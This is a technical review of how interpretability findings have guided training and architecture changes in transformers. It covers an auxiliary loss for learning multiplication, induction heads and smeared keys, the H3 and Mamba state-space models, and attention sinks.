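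Related work on agents has mixed results. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports a tool-calling direction that carries over to different tools and kinds of request. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that an agent's decisiveness was easy to read from a representation, but editing that representation didn't reliably change the agent's behaviour.

Nobody seems to have replicated Zavattari and colleagues' study. A replication would be most useful if it tested random and scrambled-label directions at the stronger dose and used logs of people supervising agents on real tasks, where requests are longer and it isn't always obvious which questions are needless.

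## A new loss that teaches a small transformer to multiply

Retraining the question-asking agents often went wrong because the explanation identified where in the models the decision is made, but not how training should connect that decision to the information they have. An explanation is more useful for training if it identifies an intermediate quantity that the network needs to compute its answer. Researchers can then add an auxiliary loss, an extra term in the training loss that penalises errors in that quantity.

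Bai, Pres and colleagues tried this on multiplication in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025). They trained a two-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. It got about 1% of new problems right, as did a 12-layer model trained only on problems and answers. The two-layer architecture got 100% when the training examples at first included written working, which the researchers gradually removed.

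*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) introduced the method of removing the working. For 12 × 34, the working lists 48 (12 × 4), then 360 (12 × 30) and the total so far, 408. On each pass through the data, Bai and colleagues deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer remained and the model had to do the intermediate steps internally. The model's success shows that two layers are enough for the task, so ordinary training must fail for a reason other than lack of capacity.

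### The running sum

Number the digits from the right, so that $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the units of the two factors. Column $k$ of the answer collects every product $a_i b_j$ with $i + j = k$. Starting from $r_{-1} = 0$, the procedure is

$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad \hat{c}_k = s_k + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

Here $s_k$ is the total of the column's products, $c_k$ is the digit to write down, and $r_k$ is the carry into the next column. Bai and colleagues call $\hat{c}_k$ the running sum. It adds the incoming carry to the column's products, and it determines both the digit and the next carry. For 12 × 34, the steps are:

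| Column $k$ | Products $s_k$ | Carry in | Running sum $\hat{c}_k$ | Digit $c_k$ | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2×4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2×3 + 1×4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1×3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Reading the digits from the bottom row up gives 408. The models also write their answers units first, so they produce the digits in the same order as the table.

With four-digit factors, the fullest column adds four products and the running sum can reach 350. A two-layer transformer also has to recompute most of the carry from the earlier products for each digit, because its second layer can read only what the first layer produced at earlier positions. A running sum that the second layer computes for one digit isn't available when it computes the next.

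### Storing products and fetching them

In the successful model, each first-layer head attends mainly to two digits at a time, one from each factor, and stores information about that pair at the position it attends from. When the model is about to write an answer digit, second-layer heads attend to the positions that hold the pairs needed to compute that digit.

For the hundreds digit $c_2$, the column's own products are $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, and the carry into the column depends mostly on $a_1b_0$ and $a_0b_1$. Bai and colleagues found the pair $a_2b_0$ at the position of $b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$ at the position of $b_2$, and $a_1b_0$ and $a_0b_1$ at the position of $c_0$. Second-layer heads attend to all three positions. It is less clear where the model gets $a_0b_0$, which has little effect on this digit.

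The heads don't strictly multiply anything. If a head puts a share $\alpha$ of its attention on one digit and the rest on the other, its output is roughly

$$\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j$$

where $A_i$ and $B_j$ are vectors for the two digits. This weighted average identifies the pair, but it isn't their product. The nonlinear MLP layers presumably do the multiplication.

Bai and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that the successful model has a mechanism the failing one lacks. First, they replaced single digits in the problems at random, 1,000 times for each combination of input position and answer digit, and measured how each model's scores for the correct answer changed. The successful model responded to all the digits that matter, while the failing model missed many links from early digits to the middle of the answer. They also trained linear probes to read $\hat{c}_k$ after the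 second layer's attention, and these were much more accurate on the successful model. The third kind of evidence is the attention patterns, averaged over 1,000 unseen problems.

The digit swaps add little to what the accuracy figures show, because the output of a model that always multiplies correctly must depend on every digit that affects the answer. The probes are more informative, since a model could encode that a digit is 4 without encoding whether the running sum was 4, 14 or 304. But Bai and colleagues report no test that swaps or removes the stored pairs, so the evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the ablation evidence for the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small.

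### Digits on a prism

In a three-dimensional view of the successful model's final activations, the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. A Fourier representation, meaning a sum of waves, nearly reproduces these activations with six terms: a constant, a sine and cosine that repeat every ten digits, another pair that repeats every five, and a term that alternates between even and odd.

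The median fit ($R^2$) was 0.99 for the final activations and 0.84 for the vectors that represent digits at the input. The 0.84 is less impressive than it looks, because fitting six coefficients to ten random points would give an $R^2$ of about 0.56 on average.

Such patterns are also common in networks that make little use of them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the number vectors of an LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger period-ten pattern than a transformer's. Yet a linear probe couldn't predict a number's last digit from the LSTM's vectors better than chance. The pattern also appears in how often each number occurs in the training text.

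People have used Fourier representations to design better inputs. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes FoNE, which represents each number with fixed sines and cosines so that addition becomes a simple operation on the representations. Multiplication doesn't simplify in the same way, and Bai and colleagues' new loss doesn't use the prism.

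### From the diagnosis to the loss

Bai and colleagues tracked the loss on each answer digit during ordinary training. The model quickly learned the first two digits it writes, $c_0$ and $c_1$, and the last, $c_7$. It later learned $c_2$, but it never mastered $c_3$ to $c_6$, even though these were by then the only digits with much loss left to reduce. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model gets stuck in a local optimum, a set of weights that small adjustments can't improve, before it learns how the middle digits depend on the distant inputs.

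The model does learn something about the middle digits. It gets about 81% of individual digits right, whereas a model that had mastered four digits and guessed the other four at random would get 55%. It may have found rules of thumb that improve its guesses but don't lead towards the full calculation.

If the problem is that training never finds the running sum, then training the network to compute the running sum should help. The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?* describes the researchers as reasoning in this order, from the diagnosis to the loss. They attached a small linear reader $w_h$ to each of two second-layer heads. At the position that produces digit $c_k$, the reader takes the head's output and predicts the running sum:

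$$z_k^h = w_h^\top\, \mathrm{ATT}_h^2(k), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h - \hat{c}_k\right)^2$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term. For 12 × 34, the first three targets are 8, 10 and 4. If a reader predicts 7 in the second column, its squared error is 9. Training on this error adjusts both the reader and the network below it, whereas training an ordinary probe leaves the network unchanged. The model doesn't use the readers to compute its answer, so it can multiply without them after training.

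With this loss, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy. It learned the outer digits first and worked inwards, with $c_5$ last. Extra capacity can't explain the improvement, because the readers add very few parameters and the 12-layer model had failed with far more.

### Did the loss need the explanation?

The running sum is part of ordinary long multiplication, and Bai and colleagues derive it from arithmetic before they examine any activations. Someone who knew only that the model got the middle digits wrong could have suggested training it on the intermediate steps. Earlier researchers had already improved models' mathematical reasoning by giving feedback on each step, and the removed-working method had shown that intermediate steps help with this task. The repaired model never saw written working, but it received eight correct intermediate values for every problem.

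The success is therefore stronger evidence for the diagnosis than for the mechanism. The loss tests fairly directly the diagnosis that ordinary training fails to find the running sum. But even if the account of heads that store and fetch pairs of digits were wrong in detail, the loss would probably still work, because it specifies a value and not how to compute it.

Examining the model's internals did help with one decision, where to attach the loss. The probes had found the running sum just after the second layer's attention, at the position that produces each digit, so the readers go on second-layer heads at those positions. But a two-layer network has few places to attach a loss, and an engineer could have tried them all. Knowing where to attach it would help much more in a network with a hundred layers.

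Bai and colleagues report no control with a different intermediate target, so it isn't clear how much the result depends on this one. They could have trained the readers to predict running sums from unrelated problems. If accuracy had still risen, the benefit would have come from disturbing a stuck training run, not from the running sum. They could also have trained the readers on $s_k$ alone, without the carry, or attached the correct target to the first layer. The diagnosis implies that training on unrelated sums should fail, but it is less clear what it implies for the other two controls. For example, a network that computes $s_k$ might work out the carries on its own.

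The paper also doesn't report the value of $\lambda$. Running sums can reach 350, so their squared errors can be far larger than the ordinary loss, and anyone repeating the experiment would need to choose $\lambda$ carefully.

The closest evidence on a different target comes from models that write out their steps as text. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes small models that learned to list every product and then add them all at once, without keeping a running total. They scored zero on a test of multi-digit multiplication. For 983 × 43, a model correctly wrote the six products 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9, but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. Correct products were not enough, as one would expect if the running sum is the difficult part. But the training and format differed too much from Bai and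 colleagues' for this result to replace a control.

An intermediate target can also do harm. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tests a transformer that applies its layers repeatedly to work out whether one point in a network of links can be reached from another. Information can travel only one link per step. When the researchers scored the model's answer after every step, it got 65–70% of questions about 12-link paths right after a single step, which it could have done only by guessing from superficial clues. It then failed on longer paths, even with plenty of steps. Scoring every step pushed the model to give the final answer before it could have worked it out. The extra target that Bai and colleagues chose was a value their model could compute from the digits already in front of it. An extra loss doesn't always help, so the choice of this one deserves some credit.

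The repaired model also offers some indirect support for the mechanism. Its first-layer heads again attend to pairs of digits, and its second layer again fetches them, although the loss has no term for pairs. But one of its second-layer heads attends to all the relevant digits at once, and the original successful model had no such head. This comparison covers only attention patterns, and the similarity may mean only that a two-layer network has few good ways to multiply.

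### Is distance the obstacle?

Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long-range dependencies, meaning that each middle digit depends on inputs spread across the whole problem. Other researchers have since taught transformers to multiply without an auxiliary loss, and some of their results don't fit this explanation well.

In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers on a million four-digit multiplications without intermediate steps. When the digits were next to each other, the model got 1% of problems right and never mastered the middle digits. This reproduces, in a larger model with more data, the failure that Bai and colleagues found, though in only one run and with answers written from the most significant digit down. Putting a space between neighbouring digits raised accuracy to 89% in the best of three runs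 and 78% in the worst.

The spaces roughly double the distance between any two digits, so they should have made the problem harder if distance alone were the obstacle. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that a space gives the model a position it can use only to prepare the next digit. Without spaces, the position that predicts the next digit also has to represent the one just written. Satariyan and colleagues haven't tested this explanation, and the extra positions also let the model do more computation. They propose trying spaces only in the problem or only in the answer, or replacing the spaces with a different filler token.

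Their analysis supports the other half of Bai and colleagues' diagnosis, that a successful model needs the running sum. They paired problems that nearly always had the same column total $s_k$ but had different carries into that column, 5 in the first problem and 10 in the second. They then copied the activation at the space before the digit from the first problem into the second. If that activation contains the carry, the second problem's digit should change to the one that a carry of 5 implies. In the fourth column, this happened in 46%, 67% and 84% of cases when they copied the activation after the third, fourth and fifth layers. Copying activations from other positions after these layers had almost no effect.

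Because the column totals matched, the copied activation might contain the carry alone or the whole running sum $\hat{c}_k$. Either way, copying it is the kind of causal test missing from Bai and colleagues' account of storing and fetching. The carry's route also varies between columns. In the fifth column, the carry first appears at the space before a neighbouring digit and later moves to its own position. A loss that required it at one fixed position and layer might therefore have interfered with a method that the network finds by itself.

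Before Bai and colleagues' study, explanations had already led to changes that worked. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) split the training loss by digit and by type of step, and examined each head's attention. In a model that multiplied by a single digit, three heads attended to three neighbouring digits, which isn't enough when one carry causes another further along. The researchers concluded that transformers have trouble with successive carries and with storing intermediate results.

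One of their changes was to have the model write the units first, so that it could use the digits it had already written. On problems with a one-digit multiplier, this raised a three-head model's accuracy from 89.8% to 99.3%. With further changes, a small transformer got more than 99.9% of five-digit multiplications right. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* (Wei, 2026) reports that these further changes included more layers, easier problems first and a more balanced mix of examples.

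Since none of these changes supplies the running sum, a model can evidently learn to multiply through ordinary next-token training under suitable conditions. This counts against a broad reading of Bai and colleagues' claim about ordinary training, but not against their comparison of two-layer models. It also shows that their 12-layer model's failure doesn't extend to every deeper model and training set. In a later paper, *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), Qiu and colleagues present similar changes as methods that help people learn arithmetic, so a teacher might have suggested them without studying the network's internals.

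Wei argues that the long-range dependency comes from writing the numbers in a row, and instead arranges two binary numbers as a grid with the product $a_i b_j$ in each cell. Multiplying then takes only local steps, in which products move diagonally into their columns and carries move to the next cell. A network with 321 parameters learned these steps from numbers of up to 6 bits, and then correctly multiplied every tested pair, up to 4,096 bits. Transformers given the same grid learned to predict single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat them on larger numbers.

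This shows that the dependency comes partly from the format, but it doesn't refute Bai and colleagues, whose models do read digits in a row. Wei's grid also supplies every product of two digits, already computed and in position. Training gave the network the correct next state at each step, so it learned from correct intermediate values, as Bai and colleagues' repaired model did. Wei tested only binary numbers, where the product of two digits is always 0 or 1.

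### Beyond multiplication

*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, criticizes interpretability researchers for usually describing what a model computes and seldom asking how to train a model to use a particular mechanism. Bai and colleagues did ask this, but they acknowledge that their loss works only for this task. The loss requires the correct value of $\hat{c}_k$ for every training example, which is easy to calculate in arithmetic. Nobody knows the equivalent quantity for most of what language models do.

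Letting the model write out its working is a more general remedy. Satariyan and colleagues' model reached 100% accuracy that way within 13,000 training steps. But a model that can multiply with written working can't necessarily do so without it. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), models trained on a mixture of multiplications with and without working were reliable when they wrote the steps and close to random guessing when they didn't. The removed-working method does teach models to answer without writing the steps, at least for four-digit multiplication, and it needs only examples of the steps, not a theory of where in the network they should happen.

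## Induction heads and the design of sequence models

With the new loss for multiplication, a network learned a computation it had previously missed, without any change to its architecture. An explanation can also imply that an architecture lacks a connection it needs, and one way to test this is to add the connection. Researchers did this with induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the same text. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a story, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry".

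### Why it takes two layers

At each position, an attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To decide how much position $i$ should attend to position $j$, it compares the query at $i$ with the key at $j$. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}$$

The weights determine how much each position's value contributes to the head's output at position $i$.

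Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers continue a pattern of the form A B … A. With "Harry" as A and "Potter" as B, the steps are:

1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Potter" now also contains the information that "Harry" came just before.
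2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "Harry". The key at "Potter" includes what the first head copied there, so the two match.
3. The induction head attends to "Potter" and copies it, which raises the score of "Potter" as the next token.

A single ordinary attention layer can't look up what followed an earlier token, because keys in the first layer depend only on the token at each position. "Potter" has the same key in "Harry Potter" as in "Beatrix Potter". A query for whatever came after "Harry" has nothing to match until a head in an earlier layer has copied information about "Harry" to the next position.

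Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, which also needs two layers. The earlier head finds the previous "Harry" and copies its position, and the later head attends to the token right after it.

### What induction heads might explain

Language models predict tokens late in a text better than early ones because they have more context to draw on. Olsson and colleagues measured this in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with at least two layers, the difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short period early in training. A loss 0.4 lower means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed no such growth and formed no induction heads.

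The changes in individual predictions also looked like induction. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models improved mostly on repeated phrases. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. A general improvement in reading comprehension would be unlikely to cause that mistake.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, even in large models. However, induction heads and in-context learning might appear together because both depend on something else. For example, models might learn how to combine layers in general at that point in training, and induction heads might be only one of several results.

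### Smeared keys

If one-layer models lack in-context learning because their keys carry no information about the previous token, then supplying that information should fix them. Olsson and colleagues therefore mixed each key with the one before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a query for "Harry" scores 10 against the pure key for "Harry" and 0 against any other. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is 0.2, the mixed key at "Potter" is four-fifths "Harry" and scores 8, while the key at "Harry" scores 2. The head then gives "Potter" about 400 times as much weight as "Harry". If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is 0.8, the scores are reversed, so the head has to learn a suitable mixture.

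The hypothesis that induction heads are the main mechanism predicted that a one-layer model with smeared keys would show the sudden improvement, and that deeper models might show it sooner. If induction heads were only one of several contributors, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time.

The one-layer model did develop in-context learning, and a two-layer model developed it earlier than usual. The comparison models had the same size and training but ordinary keys. Extra capacity can't explain the difference, because the change added only 12 numbers to each layer, one per head.

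The smeared-key experiment is a good engineering test because the main rival explanation predicts a different result. If the improvement depended on a general ability to combine attention heads across layers, smeared keys shouldn't have produced it in a model with one attention layer, which can't learn to combine heads that way.

A stricter control would smear the values or queries instead of the keys. That would add the same number of parameters and also mix neighbouring tokens, but it wouldn't let a one-layer head find the token that came after "Harry". If the explanation is right, a one-layer model with this change should still lack the sudden improvement. Olsson and colleagues also trained each model only once, and they report results with smeared keys only for one- and two-layer models.

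"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" says its experiment with a modified architecture gives only weak evidence about large models. The experiment shows that induction is enough for a large gain in in-context learning, but larger models could develop other mechanisms at the same time. Removing heads gave stronger evidence for small models. In small models without MLP layers, almost all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. The paper doesn't include a full set of these tests for its largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

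The explanation may also help predict when induction heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training could move the weights only within a 19-dimensional space, and found that three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head. The time an induction head took to form grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context should make it take about four times as long. A large model trained on ordinary text may not follow this pattern.

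### What causal scrubbing found

The account that led to smeared keys did badly under causal scrubbing. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood Research examined a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, including one clear previous-token head and two induction heads. The researchers tested only predictions that followed certain tokens, chosen because induction is especially useful after them.

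The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160. When the induction heads ran on an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. The researchers scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 gap it recovered, so a score of 35% corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

According to the simple account, the induction heads' queries and values come straight from the tokens, and their keys come only from the previous-token head. The researchers replaced everything else with activations from the unrelated text.

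| Hypothesis about what the induction heads use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also four first-layer heads exactly as they are | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| As in the third row, but treating three heads as if they read only the current token (queries only) | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

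The score for queries is low because many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way. The induction heads were trained on the changed version, so they do worse when they receive the original.

The model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" and "urs" appear again, two tokens match the earlier occurrence instead of one, and the researchers suspected that induction heads respond more strongly to such matches. As the third row shows, letting the queries and keys use three tokens captured nearly all the benefit of using other positions.

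The account in the fourth row scores highest but explains less, because it leaves four heads intact without describing what they do. Three of them often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. In the first layer, copies of a token have the same embedding, so attending to all of them has much the same effect as attending to the current one. Treating the two as equivalent for the queries lowered the score to 86% but made the account more specific.

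The parts of the simple account do better when tested separately. In a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described replacing attention patterns in two-layer models with idealised ones. Making the previous-token head attend to exactly the previous token recovered 99% of the loss from removing that head. For the induction head, a rule that attended to exact one-token matches, and otherwise to the first token of the text, recovered about 65%. Adding two-token matches recovered another 10%. These tests leave the rest of the network unchanged, whereas causal scrubbing also removes the other information that reaches the induction heads.

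An account that recovers only 35% of the gap therefore predicted the result of an architectural change. This was possible because the change relied on only one of the account's claims, that keys need information about the previous token. The details the account omits affect how well a trained model matches patterns, but a one-layer model can benefit from induction without them.

The refined account suggests a further change, letting keys and queries draw on three tokens instead of two. If the extra tokens help by matching longer patterns, the change should help most when a text contains several phrases that share a word, such as "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs Potter".

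### State-space models and recall

A transformer compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work of attention. A state-space model avoids this by summarising what it has read in a state $h$ of fixed size:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

If $h$ starts at zero, the output is

$$y_t = \sum_{n \ge 0} C A^n B\, x_{t-n}$$

When $A$, $B$ and $C$ are fixed, the weight a layer gives an earlier token depends only on how many steps ago the token appeared. The layer can always retrieve the token from five steps back, but it can't retrieve the token that followed "Harry" unless that token is always the same number of steps back.

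In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) designed a new layer, H3, after studying how earlier models failed on two artificial tasks taken from research on in-context learning. In the induction task, a special symbol appears once, followed by a letter, and the model has to produce that letter when the symbol returns. In associative recall, the model has to remember several pairs, so the sequence "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" requires the answer "2". Fu and colleagues concluded from these failures that state-space layers had trouble remembering what followed a particular token and comparing tokens across a sequence.

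H3 supplies both abilities:

$$y = Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are sequences of queries, keys and values, and $\odot$ multiplies sequences position by position. The shift layer keeps a short record of recent keys, and the diagonal layer can hold information for the rest of the sequence.

In the simplest case, the shift moves each key forward by one position and the diagonal layer forgets nothing. A head with several dimensions then computes

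$$S_t = \sum_{j \le t} v_j k_{j-1}^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

An H3 layer shifts its keys by one token, so at "Potter" it stores the value for "Potter" with the key for "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, its query retrieves "Potter". The shift serves the same purpose as a previous-token head or a smeared key, so a single H3 layer can perform associative recall. Researchers who edit facts in models attribute the same sort of key-value memory to MLP layers, but H3 fills its memory as it processes the text.

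The table compares two-layer models on the two tasks, and 12-layer models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. Random guessing would score 5% on induction and 25% on recall. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Induction | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
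| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

H3 closed almost 90% of the gap in perplexity between Gated State Spaces and the transformer, as one would expect if the missing abilities had caused the gap. But scores on the tasks don't reliably predict perplexity, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks and still predicted web text better. H3 also differs from the older models in several ways, so testing a version without the shift would better show how much of the improvement came from the part that resembles an induction head.

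With two ordinary attention layers added to each model, the H3 hybrid reached a perplexity of 19.6 and the Gated State Spaces hybrid reached 19.8, both better than the transformer. H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2. That makes sense if the two attention layers can do the recall themselves, but it also means H3's special design adds little to such a hybrid. In their main tests, Fu and colleagues used hybrids for all the larger models they trained, which had up to 2.7 billion parameters.

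### Did induction heads shape Mamba?

H3's shift and memory follow fixed rules, whatever the text contains. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state-space models, calls H3 the last and most successful attempt to make a model respond to content without giving up fixed rules of this kind. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, gave them up. In their model, $B$, $C$ and a step size $\Delta$ all depend on the current token, so the model can choose what to keep. In the simplest case, the update becomes

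$$g_t = \sigma(w \cdot x_t + b), \qquad h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

The model keeps its memory and ignores the current token when the gate $g_t$ is near 0, and replaces the memory with the token when $g_t$ is near 1. A gate fixed at 0.01 would leave only 37% of a memory after 100 tokens. A gate that depends on the token can stay near 0 through irrelevant text and rise when something important appears.

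Orgad and colleagues cite Mamba as a success for interpretability. They write that induction heads provided a mechanism that earlier state-space models lacked, and that this directly influenced Mamba's selective updates. In the introduction to the Mamba paper, Gu and Dao say they built on intuition from two tasks, selective copying and induction heads, and they later use both to test the model. The induction heads task therefore informed Mamba's design as well as its evaluation.

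Gu and Dao seem to have taken mainly a task from induction heads. Their selective update doesn't copy the previous token into a key or match a query against it. They argue that a model with fixed rules can't decide what to remember. Selective copying, a task in which the model must reproduce certain tokens in order and ignore filler scattered randomly between them, would have led to the same conclusion. Gu and Dao also prove that the gates in older recurrent networks are a special case of their selection mechanism, so someone who knew those networks could have reached a similar design without knowing about induction heads.

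For selective copying, they tested the selective layer with a good control, by putting it into three architectures in place of a non-selective one:

| Architecture | Fixed layer (S4) | Selective layer |
|---|---|---|
| Without gates | 18.3% | 97.0% |
| H3 | 57.0% | 99.7% |
| Mamba | 56.4% | 99.8% |

Selection is clearly the deciding factor here. The multiplications in H3's design help only partly. Gu and Dao say this is because the multiplications act at one position at a time, so they can't adjust for irregular spacing.

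Gu and Dao trained two-layer models on the induction task using sequences of 256 tokens. Mamba answered perfectly on sequences of up to 1,048,576 tokens, while no other model worked beyond twice the training length. Memory limits kept them from testing the attention models beyond 16,384 tokens, but those models had already failed at shorter lengths. A two-layer transformer can therefore have the right structure for induction and still learn a version that fails on longer sequences.

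This test shows how long Mamba can remember something, but not how much it can remember. Gu and Dao describe their setup as comparable to the earlier one, in which the model has to recall what followed a single special symbol. The model needs a gate that stays shut to remember one answer for a million tokens, but hundreds of pairs also take up space, which is limited in a fixed-size state. For example, the simplified H3 memory can store at most 64 pairs without interference if its keys have 64 dimensions. A transformer avoids this limit by keeping the keys and values of every token in its context.

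Mamba also did well on ordinary language. With 2.8 billion parameters, it averaged 63.3% on a set of common benchmarks. Pythia, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data, averaged 59.1%, and a Pythia model more than twice as large averaged 61.7%. These results show that the design was worth building, but not that better recall caused the higher scores, since selection also lets a model discard irrelevant text and reset its memory between documents.

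The part of Mamba that most resembles an induction head is one it inherited from H3. Before the state-space layer, Mamba applies a short convolution, which replaces each vector with a weighted sum of itself and the few before it:

$$x'_t = \sum_{n=0}^{w-1} c_n\, x_{t-n}$$

A smeared key is a convolution of this kind with $w = 2$, applied only to keys, with weights that sum to one. Fu and colleagues presented the shift as a way to remember what came just before. Gu and Dao call it a standard local convolution.

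If the explanation from induction heads is right, removing the short convolution should do the most harm to predictions that complete a repeated pair, such as "Potter" after a second "Harry", and less to predictions of a first mention. A larger window should help the model distinguish phrases that share a word, as the scrubbing results suggest. Average perplexity can't separate these effects, so a test would need to compare losses token by token, as Olsson and colleagues did with the novel. It would also have to account for the selective layer, which might learn to do some of what the convolution does.

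Evidence from trained Mamba models is still indirect. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compares Mamba's states at matching positions in repeated sequences and finds them very similar. It also reports that induction needs longer contexts to emerge in Mamba than in transformers, and strengthens as the repeated context accumulates. But almost any recurrent network would have similar states after reading the same few tokens twice, so the similarity doesn't show that Mamba uses those states to retrieve what came next. A more direct test would be to swap the state from one sequence into another and check whether the predicted token changes to match.

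## Attention sinks and changes to attention

An induction head has something to copy only when the current token has appeared earlier in the text. The rest of the time it should ideally add nothing to the residual stream, but ordinary attention doesn't allow that. The formula for attention weights is called softmax. With $x_j$ as the score for how well token $j$'s key matches the query, it is

$$a_j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_m e^{x_m}}$$

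The weights sum to one however poorly the tokens match.

Suppose a head can attend to four tokens, none of them relevant, and gives each a score of 0. Each token gets 25% of the weight, and the head outputs an average of four irrelevant values. If the head instead learns to give the first token a score of 5, that token gets e^5/(e^5 + 3), or 98%, of the weight. If the first token's value vector is also close to zero, the head outputs almost nothing. A relevant token with a score of 10 would still get 99% of the weight, so the first token suppresses the head's output only when no other token scores high enough to outweigh it.

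An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention without being relevant. It is often the first token, because every later position can attend to it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in Google's Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker that starts the text. That marker has the smallest value vector of the tokens they compared.

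### Keeping the first tokens

In a very long conversation, a transformer's store of keys and values keeps growing, so an engineer might keep only those of the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this with Llama 2 13B on a 65,000-token book. With only the latest 1,024 tokens, the model's perplexity was 5,158, too high for the model to be usable.

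Sinks explain why. In the example above, the three ordinary tokens each get 0.7% of the weight. Without the first token, they each get 33%, so a head that was adding almost nothing starts adding irrelevant information at full strength. This happens in many heads at once.

If this is correct, putting the first tokens back should repair the model, and their content shouldn't matter. Xiao and colleagues tested this with StreamingLLM, a method that keeps the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Perplexity fell to 5.40. When they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks as a control, it was 5.60. With StreamingLLM, several families of models processed 4 million tokens at a steady perplexity, up to 22.2 times faster than recomputing the recent window for every new token. The models still couldn't use anything that had left the window.

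Xiao and colleagues thought existing models use several first tokens as sinks because no single token reliably comes first in the training data. They predicted that a model trained with a special learnable token at the start of every example would need only that one as a sink. To test this, they trained three models with 160 million parameters and measured perplexity while keeping different numbers of first tokens.

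| Model | None kept | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Learnable sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |
| Softmax with an added 1 | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |

The prediction held, though the ordinary model did nearly as well with one token. The third model is more of a problem for the explanation. It uses a formula that Evan Miller proposed in 2023:

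$$a_j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{1+\sum_m e^{x_m}}$$

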